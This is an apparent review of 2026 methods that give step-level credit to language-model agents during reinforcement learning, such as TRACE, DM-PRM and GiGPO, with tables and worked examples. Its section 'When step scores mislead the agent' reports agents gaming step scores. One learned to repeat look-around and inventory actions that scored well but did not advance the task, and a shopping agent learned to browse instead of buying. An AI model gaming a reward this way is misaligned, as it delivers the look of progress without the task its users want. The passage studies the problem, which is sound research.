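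Labels from people are expensive, and the cheaper methods developed for mathematics do not transfer easily to agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes Math-Shepherd, which restarts a solution many times from a given step and labels the step correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. To do this with an agent, a researcher has to restore the files, web pages and databases to their state at that step. This is not always possible, because a website may have changed in the meantime and sending an email cannot be undone.

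### Giving step credit during training

Three methods from 2026 assign credit to individual steps during training without collecting human step labels or training a process reward model. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers search agents, Yang and colleagues cover mathematics, and Fan and colleagues cover household and shopping tasks. Each team compared its method with GRPO on the same starting model.

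| Task | Model | Source of step credit | GRPO alone | With step credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Probability of the known answer | 29.5% | 34.0% |
| Search questions | Qwen3, 30 billion | Probability of the known answer | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Olympiad-level maths | Qwen3, 4 billion | The model's corrections of its own mistakes | 32.0% | 34.9% |
| Household tasks | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Yes-or-no questions to another model | 66.3% | 90.0% |
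| Online shopping | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Yes-or-no questions to another model | 59.1% | 72.2% |

The search and maths figures are averages over four tests, and two of the maths tests count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right. The rows cover different tasks and models, so comparing the gains does not show which method is best.

**Probability of the known answer.** TRACE measures how much each search brings the agent closer to an answer that the researchers already know. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far and computes how probable it finds the correct answer. The gap $d_k$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

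$$\delta_k = \ln\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Suppose a search reduces the gap from 4 to 2, repeating that search leaves it at 2, and opening a document reduces it to 0.5. The credits for these steps are 0.69, 0 and 1.39. Their sum depends only on the first and last gaps, as in potential-based shaping, so the agent cannot increase its total credit by adding useless searches.

However, a search often finds only a link, and the answer becomes likely when the agent opens it. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two. In the example, this changes the credits to 0.65, 0.62 and 1.39. The first search now gets some credit for the document, but so does the redundant one. Looking further ahead makes this worse. On the main search benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0 per cent with GRPO, 35.6 per cent with TRACE's best settings and 28.9 per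 cent with the longest look-ahead. Giving the step credit too much weight also reduced the score, to 31.1 per cent. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences between them mean little.

TRACE needs a short answer that is known in advance, so it could not easily measure progress on an essay or on a program with many correct forms.

Yang and colleagues gave a model its own failed solution and a correct reference solution, and asked it to find the first mistake and write a better step. They tested these corrections on 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. In 32 further attempts, the model solved 29 of the problems at least once when it continued from its original mistake, and 80 when it continued from the correction. Corrections written without the reference solution led to only 47 solved problems, so most of the benefit came from having the reference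 solution to compare with.

They then trained the model to imitate the sound beginning of each failed solution followed by the correction, and applied ordinary GRPO afterwards. The good steps before the mistake are thus reinforced instead of punished. Leaving out everything after the correction worked better than imitating the complete solution, perhaps because it left the model free to explore different endings. The gain over GRPO alone was modest. On the International Mathematical Olympiad test, from which Yang and colleagues used 40 problems, accuracy rose from 23.5 to 25.6 per cent. (The paper's own average shows a larger gain because it includes the reward on the training problems.)

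DM-PRM, a method from Fan and colleagues, scores each of the agent's steps using a yes-or-no question about whether the step made progress towards completing the task. Another model, Jev 1.13, which has not been trained on the agent's steps, answers with a probability. DM-PRM then subtracts the group's average score from each score, divides by the standard deviation and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

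Suppose the average score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2. A step that scores 0.9 gets a credit of 2.5, and one that scores 0.1 gets −1.5. If both belong to a failed run with a GRPO advantage of −0.58, adding that advantage to their credits gives totals of 1.92 and −2.08. Training now reinforces the good step even though the run failed. When all the runs fail, the GRPO part is zero, but the step credit still separates useful actions from useless ones.

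This probably explains why the agent learned so quickly. On the household tasks, it reached 80 per cent success after 70 rounds of training, while GRPO had not reached it after 150. In rooms the agent had never seen, final success rose from 63.7 to 92.9 per cent. Asking the questions cost less than 20 dollars per training run. When Fan and colleagues added their credit to two methods that already gave some credit to single steps, the gain was much smaller, about 5 points in familiar rooms. The judge knew how each run had ended, so the scores partly reflect the outcome label, although most of their variation was between steps of the same run.

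### When step scores mislead the agent

The same study shows an agent exploiting step scores. Fan and colleagues replaced the judge with a simple rule that gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The agent learned to look around, examine objects and check what it was carrying, which earned a score of 1 but did not advance the task. After 60 rounds, the agent succeeded in 11 per cent of household tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37 per cent for GRPO alone and 72 per cent with the judge's scores. Each version had only one training run, but the differences are large.

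Reasonable judgements of individual steps can also train an agent to do the wrong thing. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases get low scores while its searches get high ones. When Fan and colleagues compared every step with the average of all steps, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. They corrected this by comparing purchases with other purchases and searches with other searches, and using only the outcome label to train the choice between the two. Purchases already scored below the average step before training began, so checking the average score of each kind of action beforehand is an easy precaution.

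Methods that derive step credit from outcomes avoid relying on a fallible judge, but they work well only on some tasks. GiGPO compares what happened after different runs reached the same state. On the household tasks, where agents keep returning to the same places, its success rate was 86 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for GRPO. On the search questions of Tao and colleagues, it scored about 3 points lower than GRPO with both models. Two agents searching a large document collection seldom have exactly the same information, so GiGPO may have few matching states to compare.

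Even a complete transcript may not show whether a step helped. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves this with a small example, restated here with a server. Suppose an agent restarts a server when it has a hidden fault and otherwise leaves it alone, and every run succeeds. The restart may have saved the runs with the fault, or the fault may have been harmless and a restart would have made the healthy runs fail. The transcripts are identical in both cases, but the average credit that restarting deserves is opposite.

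The direct way to settle the question is to restore the same state, try both actions and continue each run in the same way. This is practical for a coding agent in a sealed test environment. Testing every step would take too many runs, but researchers could test a sample and check whether the judge's scores agree with the results. Using a checker's verdict on the whole run avoids the need to test individual steps, but the verdict is only as reliable as the checker. A checker that looked only at final answers would have passed all the correct answers with faulty reasoning that Uesato and colleagues found. This would be a problem for a maths tutor, because students need to learn the reasoning.
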